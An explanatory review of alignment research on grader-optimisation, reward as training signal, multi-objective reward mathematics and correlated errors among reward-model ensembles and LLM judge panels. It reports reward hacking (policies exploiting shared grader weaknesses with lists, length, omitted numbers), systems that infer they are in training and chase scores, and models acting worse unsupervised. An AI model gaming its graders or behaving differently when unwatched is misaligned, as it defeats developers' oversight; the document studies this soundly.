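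Several graders may still be useful against an actor with limited time or ability, because it may never find a rare exploit. Another participant, who had written about multiple metrics in social settings, agreed that using several metrics makes exploitation more complex but said it has other drawbacks. Someone asked whether a perfect grader would solve the problem and was told that it would in theory but not in practice.

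### What critics of Turner reply

Several readers doubted there was any alternative. One thought that people also choose plans by imagining several and grading them. Turner and Baker's clarified definition excludes that case. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but is not a grader-optimiser. That label would fit someone whose only goal in life was to find the plan they would rate most fun.

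A smaller search is safer but still risky. Another objection in the discussion was that people consider only a few plans at a time and still fall for scams, cults and strange ideologies, some of which they invent themselves while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. The same exchange noted that charitable funders read many proposals written to impress them, and that they respond by trying to make their evaluations harder to fool, not by concluding that grant-making is bound to fail. The reply was that funders have to deal with the applicants who exist, whereas AI designers can choose not to build a system that tries to impress its evaluators.

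A more damaging reply is that the mother of the boy who simply values hard work has to instil that value somehow, and the process can go wrong. One critic imagined a boy who comes to value difficult challenges instead, and so enrols in harder and harder courses while his marks get worse. Another reader said that two children could draw different lessons from the same guidance, both consistent with everything their parents had told them. Giving an agent values directly therefore requires a specification too, even if the designers supply it through examples and rewards.

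Turner accepts that nobody knows how to do this perfectly but thinks values can be slightly wrong without causing disaster. Someone who loves their mother imperfectly still doesn't look for ways to fake that love, whereas a grader-optimiser looks for its grader's worst mistake. The difference matters when the error is small and confined to unusual cases, but it matters less if the agent has learned to value the wrong thing altogether, such as pictures of diamonds rather than real diamonds, because it will then pursue that thing with all its ability.

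Other critics say that the objection holds only for simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of possible plans. A grader that drew on a billion patterns, marked down plans that seemed underhanded and kept learning would be much harder to fool. This is a reasonable limit on the argument, but the actor would still have an incentive to fool the grader.

Turner also limited the argument to what a finished agent wants, so it does not cover the use of graders to train the agent. Developers who train a chatbot with three reward models have not necessarily built one that cares about those models' scores. That depends on how training shapes goals.

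### A fixed reward without a matching goal

Turner addressed that question in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the usual methods, a reward makes the computation that led to it more likely to happen again. The trained system need not represent the reward, let alone pursue it. For example, the thermostat that learned to keep a room near 70°F would still heat the room when it got cold, even if someone disconnected the thermostat's reward after training.

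If this is right, a system trained on a fixed target need not end up pursuing one. Training with three graders might give an assistant a loose collection of habits, such as checking sources, apologising for mistakes and refusing to help with weapons, without making it pursue any score. Spizzirri argues that a system trained on a reward model may only simulate following values, as a lookup table simulates arithmetic, and that it really values its performance on the reward model. The second claim doesn't follow, because the same behaviour in training is compatible with many goals besides reward-seeking.

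There are good arguments on the other side. If a system stumbles on a way to cheat, training will reinforce the cheating whether or not the system wanted reward. Turner's critics have pointed out that existing training set-ups contain many software weaknesses that a roughly human-level agent could exploit. A capable system might also work out that it is in training and what the graders reward. Aiming for a high score would then raise its reward on every task, while caring about sources or honesty would raise it only when the graders noticed. Training therefore has some tendency to produce grader-optimisers, even if nobody intends to build one.

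A goal that differs from the reward is not necessarily better. Designers who reward honesty may get a system that values sounding honest or pleasing people who ask about honesty. Such a system is free of the target its designers set only because they failed to teach it what they meant.

### Which claims could evidence settle?

No experiment could close Hume's gap, because its result would be another fact. Berlin's claim is also philosophical, but experiments can test something close to it. Researchers could find people who have no preference between two moderation policies, improve one policy slightly, and ask them again. If they still had no preference, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, that would suggest they had not simply judged the policies equally good. There might still be a correct ranking that they had overlooked.

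Spizzirri's claim about changing meanings is easier to test. Annotators could judge the same answers for transparency every year, with one group using the original written definition and another using their current understanding of the word. A growing gap between the groups would show that the objective had drifted. To show that AI caused the drift, researchers would also need to compare heavy AI users with people who rarely use AI. A platform can also measure the practical burden of choosing from the frontier by counting how often its remaining policies disagree about a post.

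Spizzirri cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues as evidence that the danger already exists. In the study, leading models acting as agents pursued misaligned objectives far more often than would be expected from evaluations under supervision. This is good evidence that behaviour in one setting doesn't reliably predict behaviour in another. But ordinary gaps in the training data could produce the same result, so the study doesn't show that plural values or shifting concepts caused it.

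Turner's two claims need different tests. To test the claim about grader-optimisation, researchers could let an actor search through more and more plans while the graders stay the same, and compare the winning plans' scores with a measure that the actor never sees. To test the claim about reward, they could train a robot to collect diamonds, using a camera as the grader and never showing the robot a picture of a diamond. They could then offer it a choice between a real diamond and a photograph that the camera scores more highly. If the robot understood how the camera worked and still took the diamond, that would be evidence for Turner's view. If it took the photograph, it might want a high score, or it might have learned to value things that look like diamonds. The researchers would need to swap the camera for a different grader to find out which.

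## Whether separate rewards can be reduced to one number

Whether several rewards can be reduced to one is a mathematical question, so part of the disagreement can be settled without experiments. The result varies by goal and depends mainly on whether the designers care about averages or about each individual answer, and on whether the policy may choose at random.

### The compromise that no weighted sum picks

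In the earlier example of three assistants, Policy A did whatever anyone asked and scored 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. Policy B refused everything and scored (0, 10), and Policy C scored (4, 4). Give helpfulness a weight w between 0 and 1, and give harmlessness the rest. The weighted sums are then:

A = 10w

B = 10(1 − w)

C = 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4

When w is 0.5, A and B both score 5. Any other value of w raises one of them above 5. So whatever the weights, A or B scores higher than C, even though neither is better than C on both objectives.

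A graph shows why no weighted sum favours C. With helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical one, C lies below the straight line from A to B. Policies with equal weighted sums also lie on a straight line, which moves outwards as the sum increases. The maximum is reached when this line is as far out as it can go while still touching an available policy. It then touches A, B or the whole edge between them, and has already passed C. A better compromise at (6, 6) would lie beyond that edge, and would have the highest weighted sum for any weight on helpfulness between 0.4 and 0.6.

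Rejecting C may be right. If only averages matter, an operator has no reason to choose C, because using A for half of all conversations and B for the other half averages (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives.

But alternating means helping with half of the dangerous requests and refusing half of the harmless ones. An operator who wants every answer to be balanced can score each answer by its lower component. If all of a policy's answers get the same scores, every answer from A or B earns 0, so alternating between them averages 0. C earns 4 each time, the highest score. This score is again one number, although it isn't a weighted sum.

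The order of averaging and taking the lower score matters. The alternating assistant gets 0 if we take the lower score of each answer and then average, but 5 if we average each objective first and then take the lower result. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal, including both orders. It calls everything that happens in one run a history. It proves that combining the objectives within each history can express exactly the same goals as giving each history a single number, whereas combining them after averaging can express goals that no such number can.

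### Why averages usually lead back to weights

A general theorem supports the view that separate rewards can be reduced to one number. If policies may randomise and only the expected total of each reward matters, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the rewards.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) sets out the two facts behind it. First, a policy's expected total of any reward is a sum over every action in every situation, where each term is how often the policy takes that action there multiplied by the reward for it. Later steps count for less in these frequencies if the designers discount the future. Second, mixing two policies can mix their frequencies, and therefore every total, in any proportion. So if two points on the graph are achievable, every point on the line between them is too.

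The achievable region therefore has no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the region's outer edge, so some straight line touches the region at that point without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the policy maximises the weighted sum. The alternating assistant at (5, 5), for instance, maximises the sum with equal weights.

This limits the benefit of training several policies and letting users choose among them later. If the options include random mixtures of policies and users care only about average rewards, any policy they pick from the frontier scores highest, or ties for highest, under some fixed weighting of the rewards.

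The assumption about randomising matters in practice. Szepesvári points out that a business may struggle to justify choosing at random what each customer sees, since this raises questions of accountability and reproducibility. If the operator rules out mixtures, C returns to the Pareto frontier, but no choice of weights will select it.

Ruling out randomness also makes the problem harder to solve. When all the rewards share one discount rate, checking whether a randomised policy can meet a set of limits only requires solving linear inequalities, which computers usually do efficiently. For policies that never randomise, the same check is NP-hard, at least as hard as deciding whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start.

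### A limit that no penalty can reproduce

A policy can maximise a weighted sum of rewards without being the only policy that does, and this matters when a design includes a limit. Suppose an assistant can either refer a question to a human expert, which earns a reward of 1 and takes one unit of the expert's time, or answer alone, which earns 0 and takes no expert time. The experts have time for half of the questions, so the assistant can use at most 0.5 units per question on average. If it refers each question with probability p, its average reward and its average use of expert time are both p. The best policy within the limit is to refer half of the questions.

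Now replace the limit with a fixed penalty of λ for each unit of the experts' time. The assistant's average score is:

p − λp = (1 − λ)p

If λ is below 1, the assistant scores highest by referring every question, which overloads the experts. If λ is above 1, it scores highest by referring none, which leaves them idle. At exactly 1, every value of p scores 0. The theorem still holds, because the right policy of referring half of the questions maximises this weighted sum, but every other policy does too, so training on the sum would not favour the right one. A more sophisticated reward for each action would not help, since it would still have to make referring worth more than, less than or the same as answering alone.

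The difficulty is general because an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with finitely many situations and actions always has at least one best policy that never randomises. If a limit makes every policy that doesn't randomise worse than some mixture, even the ideal penalty must leave the mixture tied with policies that are wrong for the original problem. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three at random, always playing rock does as well as anything else. But the opponent could then switch to paper, so playing at random is the only strategy the opponent can't exploit. Similarly, the solution to a constrained problem is the one that would hold up if somebody could readjust the penalty.

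Szepesvári's own example shows another difference from ordinary rewards, because the best behavior from a starting point depends on how often runs start there. Each run starts on the left or on the right, and only the first step counts. Starting on the right earns +1 on both the main reward and a second reward, which must average at least 0 across runs. On the left, the system can stay put and earn 0 on both, or move and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If 60% of runs start on the left, the system can move in at most two thirds of those runs. If 75% do, it can move in at most one third.

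So the best behaviour on the left depends on how often runs start on the right. This never happens with an ordinary reward, because a single policy is best from every starting point. If a chatbot had a limit on average harm, how frank it could be on a risky question would depend on how many harmless questions other people were asking.

### Penalties that keep moving

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial case. A robot has a base and two regions to monitor. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

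A weighted reward would give 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second. If both weights are below 1, the robot does best by returning to base whenever it can, which takes up half its time and leaves too little for the two regions. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the robot does best by settling in the first region forever. If λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it does best by settling in the second. If both weights equal 1, every policy gets the same total reward.

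The standard method for enforcing limits adjusts the weights during training, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the policy developers have when they stop training may be one of the bad ones. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the weights while the robot works, and include the current weights in its description of the situation. A region's weight rises while the robot is elsewhere and falls while the robot is there, so it tracks how far the robot is behind on the time it must spend in that region.

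In a simulation of the three-place problem, the robot switched between always leaving the first region and always staying there. Neither policy meets the requirement alone, but the robot's average over time came to a third. In a larger test, the robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 long runs. The researchers also proved that, under standard assumptions, the method meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward.

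The robot follows a weighted sum of the rewards at every moment, but the weights change, and no fixed weighted sum would select its behavior over time. The required shares of its time stay fixed throughout.

### How a limit breaks the axioms

Bowling and colleagues give a small example in which a limit on an average reward violates independence and continuity, two of the four axioms that a utility function requires. An agent moves left or right twice. The histories LL and RL each earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward, LR earns 0 and −1, and RR earns 0 and 1. The agent should maximise the main reward while keeping the second reward's average at 0 or more.

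| Option | Main reward | Second reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL or RR, at even odds | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| LL for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| The first option or RR, at even odds | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| LL or RR, at even odds | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The first option is preferred to LL because LL breaks the limit. The last two rows mix each of these options with an even chance of RR. Independence requires the preference to stay the same after mixing, but it reverses, because both mixtures are within the limit and the one containing LL earns more.

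Continuity fails because the limit is a cliff. Take an even chance of LR or RR, which earns 0 on both rewards and so ranks between the first option and LL. Some gamble between those two ought to be exactly as good as this middle option. But any chance of LL, however small, pushes the second reward below 0 and makes the gamble worse than the middle option. With no chance of LL, the gamble is better. There is no break-even point. (The paper names RR as the worst option here, but RR is within the limit, so the argument needs something like LL instead.)

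A defender of the axioms could say that such preferences are confused, which is a fair criticism for some goals. The reversal makes sense for the experts' time, since one option's unused hours can make up for another's extra hours. It makes less sense for harm, since safe answers don't undo a dangerous one and designers can limit the harm from each answer instead. A single number can represent that limit, for instance by giving the lowest possible score to any answer that exceeds it.

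### A moving reward with a fixed objective

Limits on averages belong to a larger family of problems that Zahavy and colleagues studied in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of situations, actions and their consequences. In a convex MDP, the goal is to minimise a bowl-shaped function of how often the policy visits each situation. Examples include learning to imitate an expert and exploring an environment thoroughly. Some goals in this family cannot be expressed as a fixed reward for each step.

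For example, a robot might have to divide its time evenly between two rooms. If d is the share of its time in the first room, the designers can ask it to minimise:

d² + (1 − d)²

The result is 1 if the robot stays in one room, and falls to its lowest value, 0.5, if the robot splits its time equally. A fixed reward for each room would again either favour one room or give every split the same total reward.

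The solution is to treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the robot's policy and the other keeps changing the reward. In this example, the second player can set each room's reward to minus twice the share of time the robot has spent there so far. After spending 80% of its time in the first room, the robot gets −1.6 for a step there and −0.4 for a step in the second, so it does better to move. As the shares even out, both rewards approach −1.

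This works because a bowl-shaped curve can be rebuilt from the straight lines that touch it from below. At any point, the curve is as high as the highest line. Each line corresponds to an ordinary fixed reward, and the second player has to find the line that is highest for the robot's current behaviour. An ordinary learning algorithm can then handle the first player's side, so in that sense reward is enough as long as somebody or something keeps changing it.

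The designers wrote down d² + (1 − d)² before the robot's first step, and that formula determines every later change in the rewards. Someone who saw only the rewards might miss this fixed target, because the room with the higher reward keeps changing. In constrained training, a fixed limit likewise determines how the penalty changes.

### Which rankings a reward for each step can express

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a rule for ranking policies by their expected totals on several objectives can be expressed as a single reward for each step only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Ranking policies by their worst total can't be expressed this way unless one objective is always the lowest. Except in similarly trivial cases, neither can lexicographic ordering, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, or maximising one objective subject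 to a limit on another.

Assistants A and B show why no single per-step reward can reproduce the worst-total rule. The lower of each assistant's two averages is 0, so the rule ranks them equally. Alternating between them raises the lower average to 5, so the rule ranks the mixture higher. But under any per-step reward, a mixture's total is the average of its parts' totals, so a reward that ranks A and B equally must rank the mixture equally too.

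Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one about groups that the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. Harsanyi showed that if the preferences of the group and of each member can be represented by utility functions, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The theorem applies only to ranking all policies, which is harder than rewarding one particular policy. Skalse and Abate defend this stricter test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the flawed ones correctly. The theorem also covers only rules that use each objective's average. Scoring every answer by its lower component does not use those averages, so it can still be a single reward.

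Memory helps with some of the remaining goals, as it did for the taxi that had to return by the other route. Suppose an agent collects red and blue tokens, and its final score is the size of its smaller pile. No fixed reward per token always adds up to that score. But if the agent keeps count of both colors, it can receive a reward of 1 whenever the smaller pile grows, and these rewards add up to the final score. Counting within a single run would not help if the score were instead the lower of the two colors' averages across many runs.

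Attitudes to risk raise a related problem. Skalse and Abate mention someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. One number for each complete history can express this preference if that number is the square root of the total reward, because the guaranteed option then scores about 2.2 and the gamble averages about 1.7. But the square root of a total isn't the sum of the square roots of its parts, and whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on what the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate proved that, under ordinary discounting, no other step-by-step reward can reproduce this kind of curved function of the total over all possible histories.

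Even a goal with only one part may have no single reward that works in every environment. Skalse and Abate proved this for instructions such as "always be able to return to the start", which concern what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. In a known environment, designers can still list the situations with no way back and penalise them.

### Objectives that discount the future differently

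Weighted sums themselves run into trouble when the objectives value the future differently. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with an agent that can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. Work earns 0.3 and keeps 90% of its value for each day of delay. Adding the two objectives together gives the following totals:

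| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent should play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proved that this conflict is unavoidable for any method that can combine every set of objectives, whatever their discount rates, and meets a few reasonable conditions. The combined preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and treat two options as equal whenever they are equal on every objective. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combination must then be a weighted sum of the objectives. The preferences must also be consistent over time, so that today's preferences about tomorrow match the ones held tomorrow. A combined reward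 that depends only on the current situation would then need a single discount rate equal to both the rate for work and the rate for play, which is impossible because the two rates differ.

The agent can keep to its plan if the weights depend on the past. After each day, it multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, so play's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 and work's from 1 to 0.9. On the second day, playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, and once those numbers are part of the situation, a single reward for each step is enough again.

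### Beyond one number, but still settled in advance

The goals above go beyond a fixed weighted sum to different degrees. Some need only a different number, and others have no suitable number at all:

| Goal | Can a fixed weighted sum express it? | Can one number per history express it? | What people settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average at known weights | Yes | Yes | The weights |
| Balance within every answer | No | Yes | The use of the lower score |
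| Caution about the total | No | Yes | The curve |
| Consistent plans with different discount rates | Only if the weights change each step | Yes | The discount rates and starting weights |
| A limit on an average | No | No | The limit |
| The lower of two averages | No | No | The use of the lower average |
| An even split of time | No | No | The measure of evenness |
| Lexicographic ordering of averages | No | No | The order of priority |

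Some designs with separate rewards therefore do what no single fixed reward could, as their advocates claim. The last four rows are counterexamples to the strongest form of the reward hypothesis, unless its defenders rule out those goals as irrational. The defenders are right that many designs with several scores, including the usual weighted sum of graders, are equivalent to a single reward.

Neither side's mathematics is relevant to whether the target was fixed beforehand. Subramani and colleagues define each of their 17 kinds of goal as a complete ranking of the possible policies in an environment, and they take that ranking as given. Some kinds can express rankings that others can't, and one of the broadest lets the designers write down any ranking they like. A lexicographic rule can express goals that no scalar reward can and still do exactly what its designers chose at the start. A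 weighted sum can remain open to revision if the people it serves meet every month to change the weights.

Pitis found that if an agent must always agree with its earlier plans, its preferences at the first step determine everything it does afterwards. Pitis argues that later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes, and proposes a compromise in which the influence of past preferences fades. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten days instead of constantly. Under full consistency, it plays once and then works forever. If past preferences keep 90% of their influence at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this second plan is worth 3.105, slightly less than the first plan's 3.200, but it takes later preferences into account. The designers still choose how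 quickly the influence of old preferences fades.

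## Whether different graders make different mistakes

Graders that all make the same mistakes protect no better than one, so the argument for using several depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

### What averaging removes

Suppose that n graders' errors all have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread. Any two graders' errors have a correlation of c, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average score's error, as a share of one grader's, is then:

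c + (1 − c)/n

The formula follows from splitting each grader's error into a part shared by all graders, which accounts for a fraction c of the variance, and a part unique to that grader. Averaging divides the variance of the unique parts by n, because unrelated errors partly cancel out, but leaves the shared part unchanged.

| Correlation | 3 graders | 10 graders | 100 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
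| 0 | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% | 90% |

Averaging the scores of ten graders leaves 10% of a single grader's error variance if their errors are unrelated, but 55% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding ninety more graders with the same correlation would barely reduce it further. The ten correlated graders therefore reduce the variance only as much as about 1.8 independent graders would (1 divided by 0.55).

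Shared errors matter even more when plans are chosen by searching for high scores. The earlier example searched through a million plans, each really worth 5. The winning plan scored 9.9 with one grader and 6.2 with the average of 16 independent graders. If the 16 graders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the winning plan would score about 8.5.

The formula also understates the problem, because it describes errors on answers that nobody selected for their scores. When ten graders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the shared part makes up 91% of the variance in their average error. So when an answer's average score is too high, most of the excess usually comes from a mistake the graders share. Training makes such answers more common. It may also push the policy towards unusual answers, for which nobody has measured the correlation.

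*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses an optimistic case in which a developer draws reward models at random from a population whose average score is exactly right. A policy trained on the average of the sampled models' scores would approach the best achievable true reward as the ensemble grew. With n models, the shortfall would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it would take four times as many models. But developers often fine-tune all the reward models in an ensemble from the same base model. If those reward models share flawed preferences, a larger ensemble only reproduces those preferences more precisely.

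### Reward models that differ by a random seed

Early experiments with ensembles were encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a "gold" standard, in place of people, to label pairs of answers. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labelled data. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

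They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last method penalises answers on which the reward models disagree. With a multiple of 0.5, the earlier exploit that scored 10, 10 and 1 would score −2 instead of its average of 7, while the honest answer that scored 7, 7 and 6 would lose only about 0.1.

One test used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With flipped labels, using the mean to pick from more and more answers eventually led to choices that the gold model scored lower, while the two cautious rules showed no such decline. All three rules ended up ahead of a typical single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original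 model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance considerably.

The set-up favored ensembles in one respect, because the labels were flipped at random and so contained no pattern for all five reward models to learn. Human annotators make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an answer because it is longer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained on human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more mixed conclusion. They also varied the reward models at an earlier stage, pretraining. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch, with different random seeds and different samples of the same text collection, then fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The researchers could then compare ensembles whose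 five members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't.

In one test, the reward models picked the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the starting policy. With the largest reward models, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining also helped in reinforcement learning. The gains were smallest when the goal was factual accuracy, perhaps because every reward model rewarded writing very little.

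Even the more varied ensembles had weaknesses. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. The same happened when they trained policies on three of the five ensemble members individually. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. Policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

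Disagreement among the reward models did not reveal these habits, although it did rise in other cases. When the researchers trained a policy on one reward model, the models' rankings of its answers agreed less and less. A policy trained on the whole ensemble can avoid answers the models disagree about and move towards features they all overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are far from their training data. A low average correlation among the models is therefore weak reassurance, since a policy may be able to exploit a single weakness they share.

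### Cheaper ensembles

Because pretraining several models is expensive, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three separate final layers and used the lowest of their three scores. This worked about as well as three complete reward models and needed much less memory. The similar performance suggests that three complete models fine-tuned from the same starting point may add little variety beyond what three final layers provide.

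In weight averaging, developers fine-tune several reward models under different conditions and average their parameters, much as Rewarded Soups does with policies. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than one member. *UMM-RM* (2025) attributes more reliable scores on unfamiliar data to this approach. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work on weight averaging covers only models with shared pretraining, so it leaves out variety in pretraining, which helped most in their experiments. The averaged model also returns only one score, so developers can't use disagreement between members as a warning.

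### Judges from different developers

A panel of language models from several companies seems to offer more variety than copies of one model. The usual argument for such a panel is the Condorcet jury theorem (1785). If nine judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors can reduce this advantage, or even make the panel less accurate than a single judge.

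*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs from the same developer agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers.

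A judge that shares a model's misconception marks the model's wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer. In training, this would reward the policy for mistakes its graders also make.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked more closely at whether agreement rises with capability. Two models that are right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

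Their judges also favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model from Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

Part of the measured similarity may arise because some questions are hard for every model. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that allowing for each question's difficulty greatly reduced or reversed the excess agreement. That result depends on which models researchers use to estimate difficulty. The dispute matters less for a grading panel than for judging whether AI companies are building interchangeable products, because an answer that every judge wrongly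 accepts earns the reward whether the cause is shared training data or a hard question.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted these correlations into a number of votes. Nine judges from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth:

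9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

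Using judges from different developers helped little. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step also reduced it to 1.9. More complex ways of combining the votes generally recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. The only method that recovered more did so on one dataset, and it did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

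Some of the questions are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the human majority may not be mistaken. But on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel supplied only 2.7 effective votes. In choosing the better of two answers, a task closer to reward modelling, it supplied 2.0. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators supplied between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the sentence tasks. Replacing some model judges with people might therefore make a panel's votes more independent than adding another company's model would.

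Asking one model repeatedly has a similar limit. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had models predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of something such as a web page. Sixteen votes from one model were worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Predictions were slightly more accurate when two different models' panels were unanimous, but this happened in only 21% of the tests.

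Correlations also vary a lot between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair in Kohli's main test, with a correlation of 0.60. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Some pairs of judges may therefore complement each other well on a particular task, but developers would have to measure this for that task.

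### Judges that work in a different way

Kohli's judges were all language models that write text, so a judge with another design might have different weaknesses. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. They had Jev and three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judge essays, chatbot replies and other texts by the same written criteria, then compared the verdicts with human ones.

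In the 84 cases where Jev was most confidently wrong about criteria with several levels, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96% of the time, when about 50% would be expected if their errors were independent. Neither more reasoning effort nor larger models from the same companies helped. Language models repeated the most confident errors of Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, slightly less often, at 86.5%. A panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the most accurate single judge.

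Graders' errors overlap most when the graders are confident, so these figures don't describe every mistake. Human raters had also disagreed with one another in many of the 84 cases. Even so, training will push a policy toward answers that receive confidently high scores, which is where a second opinion helped least. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also found that weak and strong verifiers fail in similar ways.

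Fewer experiments use a panel during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model on grade-school maths without showing it the correct answers. Four models, including the one in training, judged each solution, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities of answering "Yes". The trained model's accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. The panel made the reward smoother but did not prevent reward hacking. Including the trained model among its own graders may have made the hacking worse, although the other three graders did not change during training.

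Checking the result with a separate judge doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained on small judges that reason before scoring also received rising scores from a much larger judge that took no part in training. Policies trained on small judges that did not reason showed severe reward hacking. The larger judge's rising scores could reflect better answers or a weakness that it shares with the small judges, and another language model's approval isn't enough to tell which.

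### Different mistakes and different criteria

All these measurements treat one verdict as correct and any other as an error, but graders can disagree because they apply different standards. On essays by people learning English, human raters gave 36% of their marks at the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models gave at most 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, the judges applied the criteria consistently, and rewriting the criteria would help more than adding judges. This explanation is untested, and it doesn't fit the results for the Decider, which had the same criteria and came close to the raters' accuracy on the essays.

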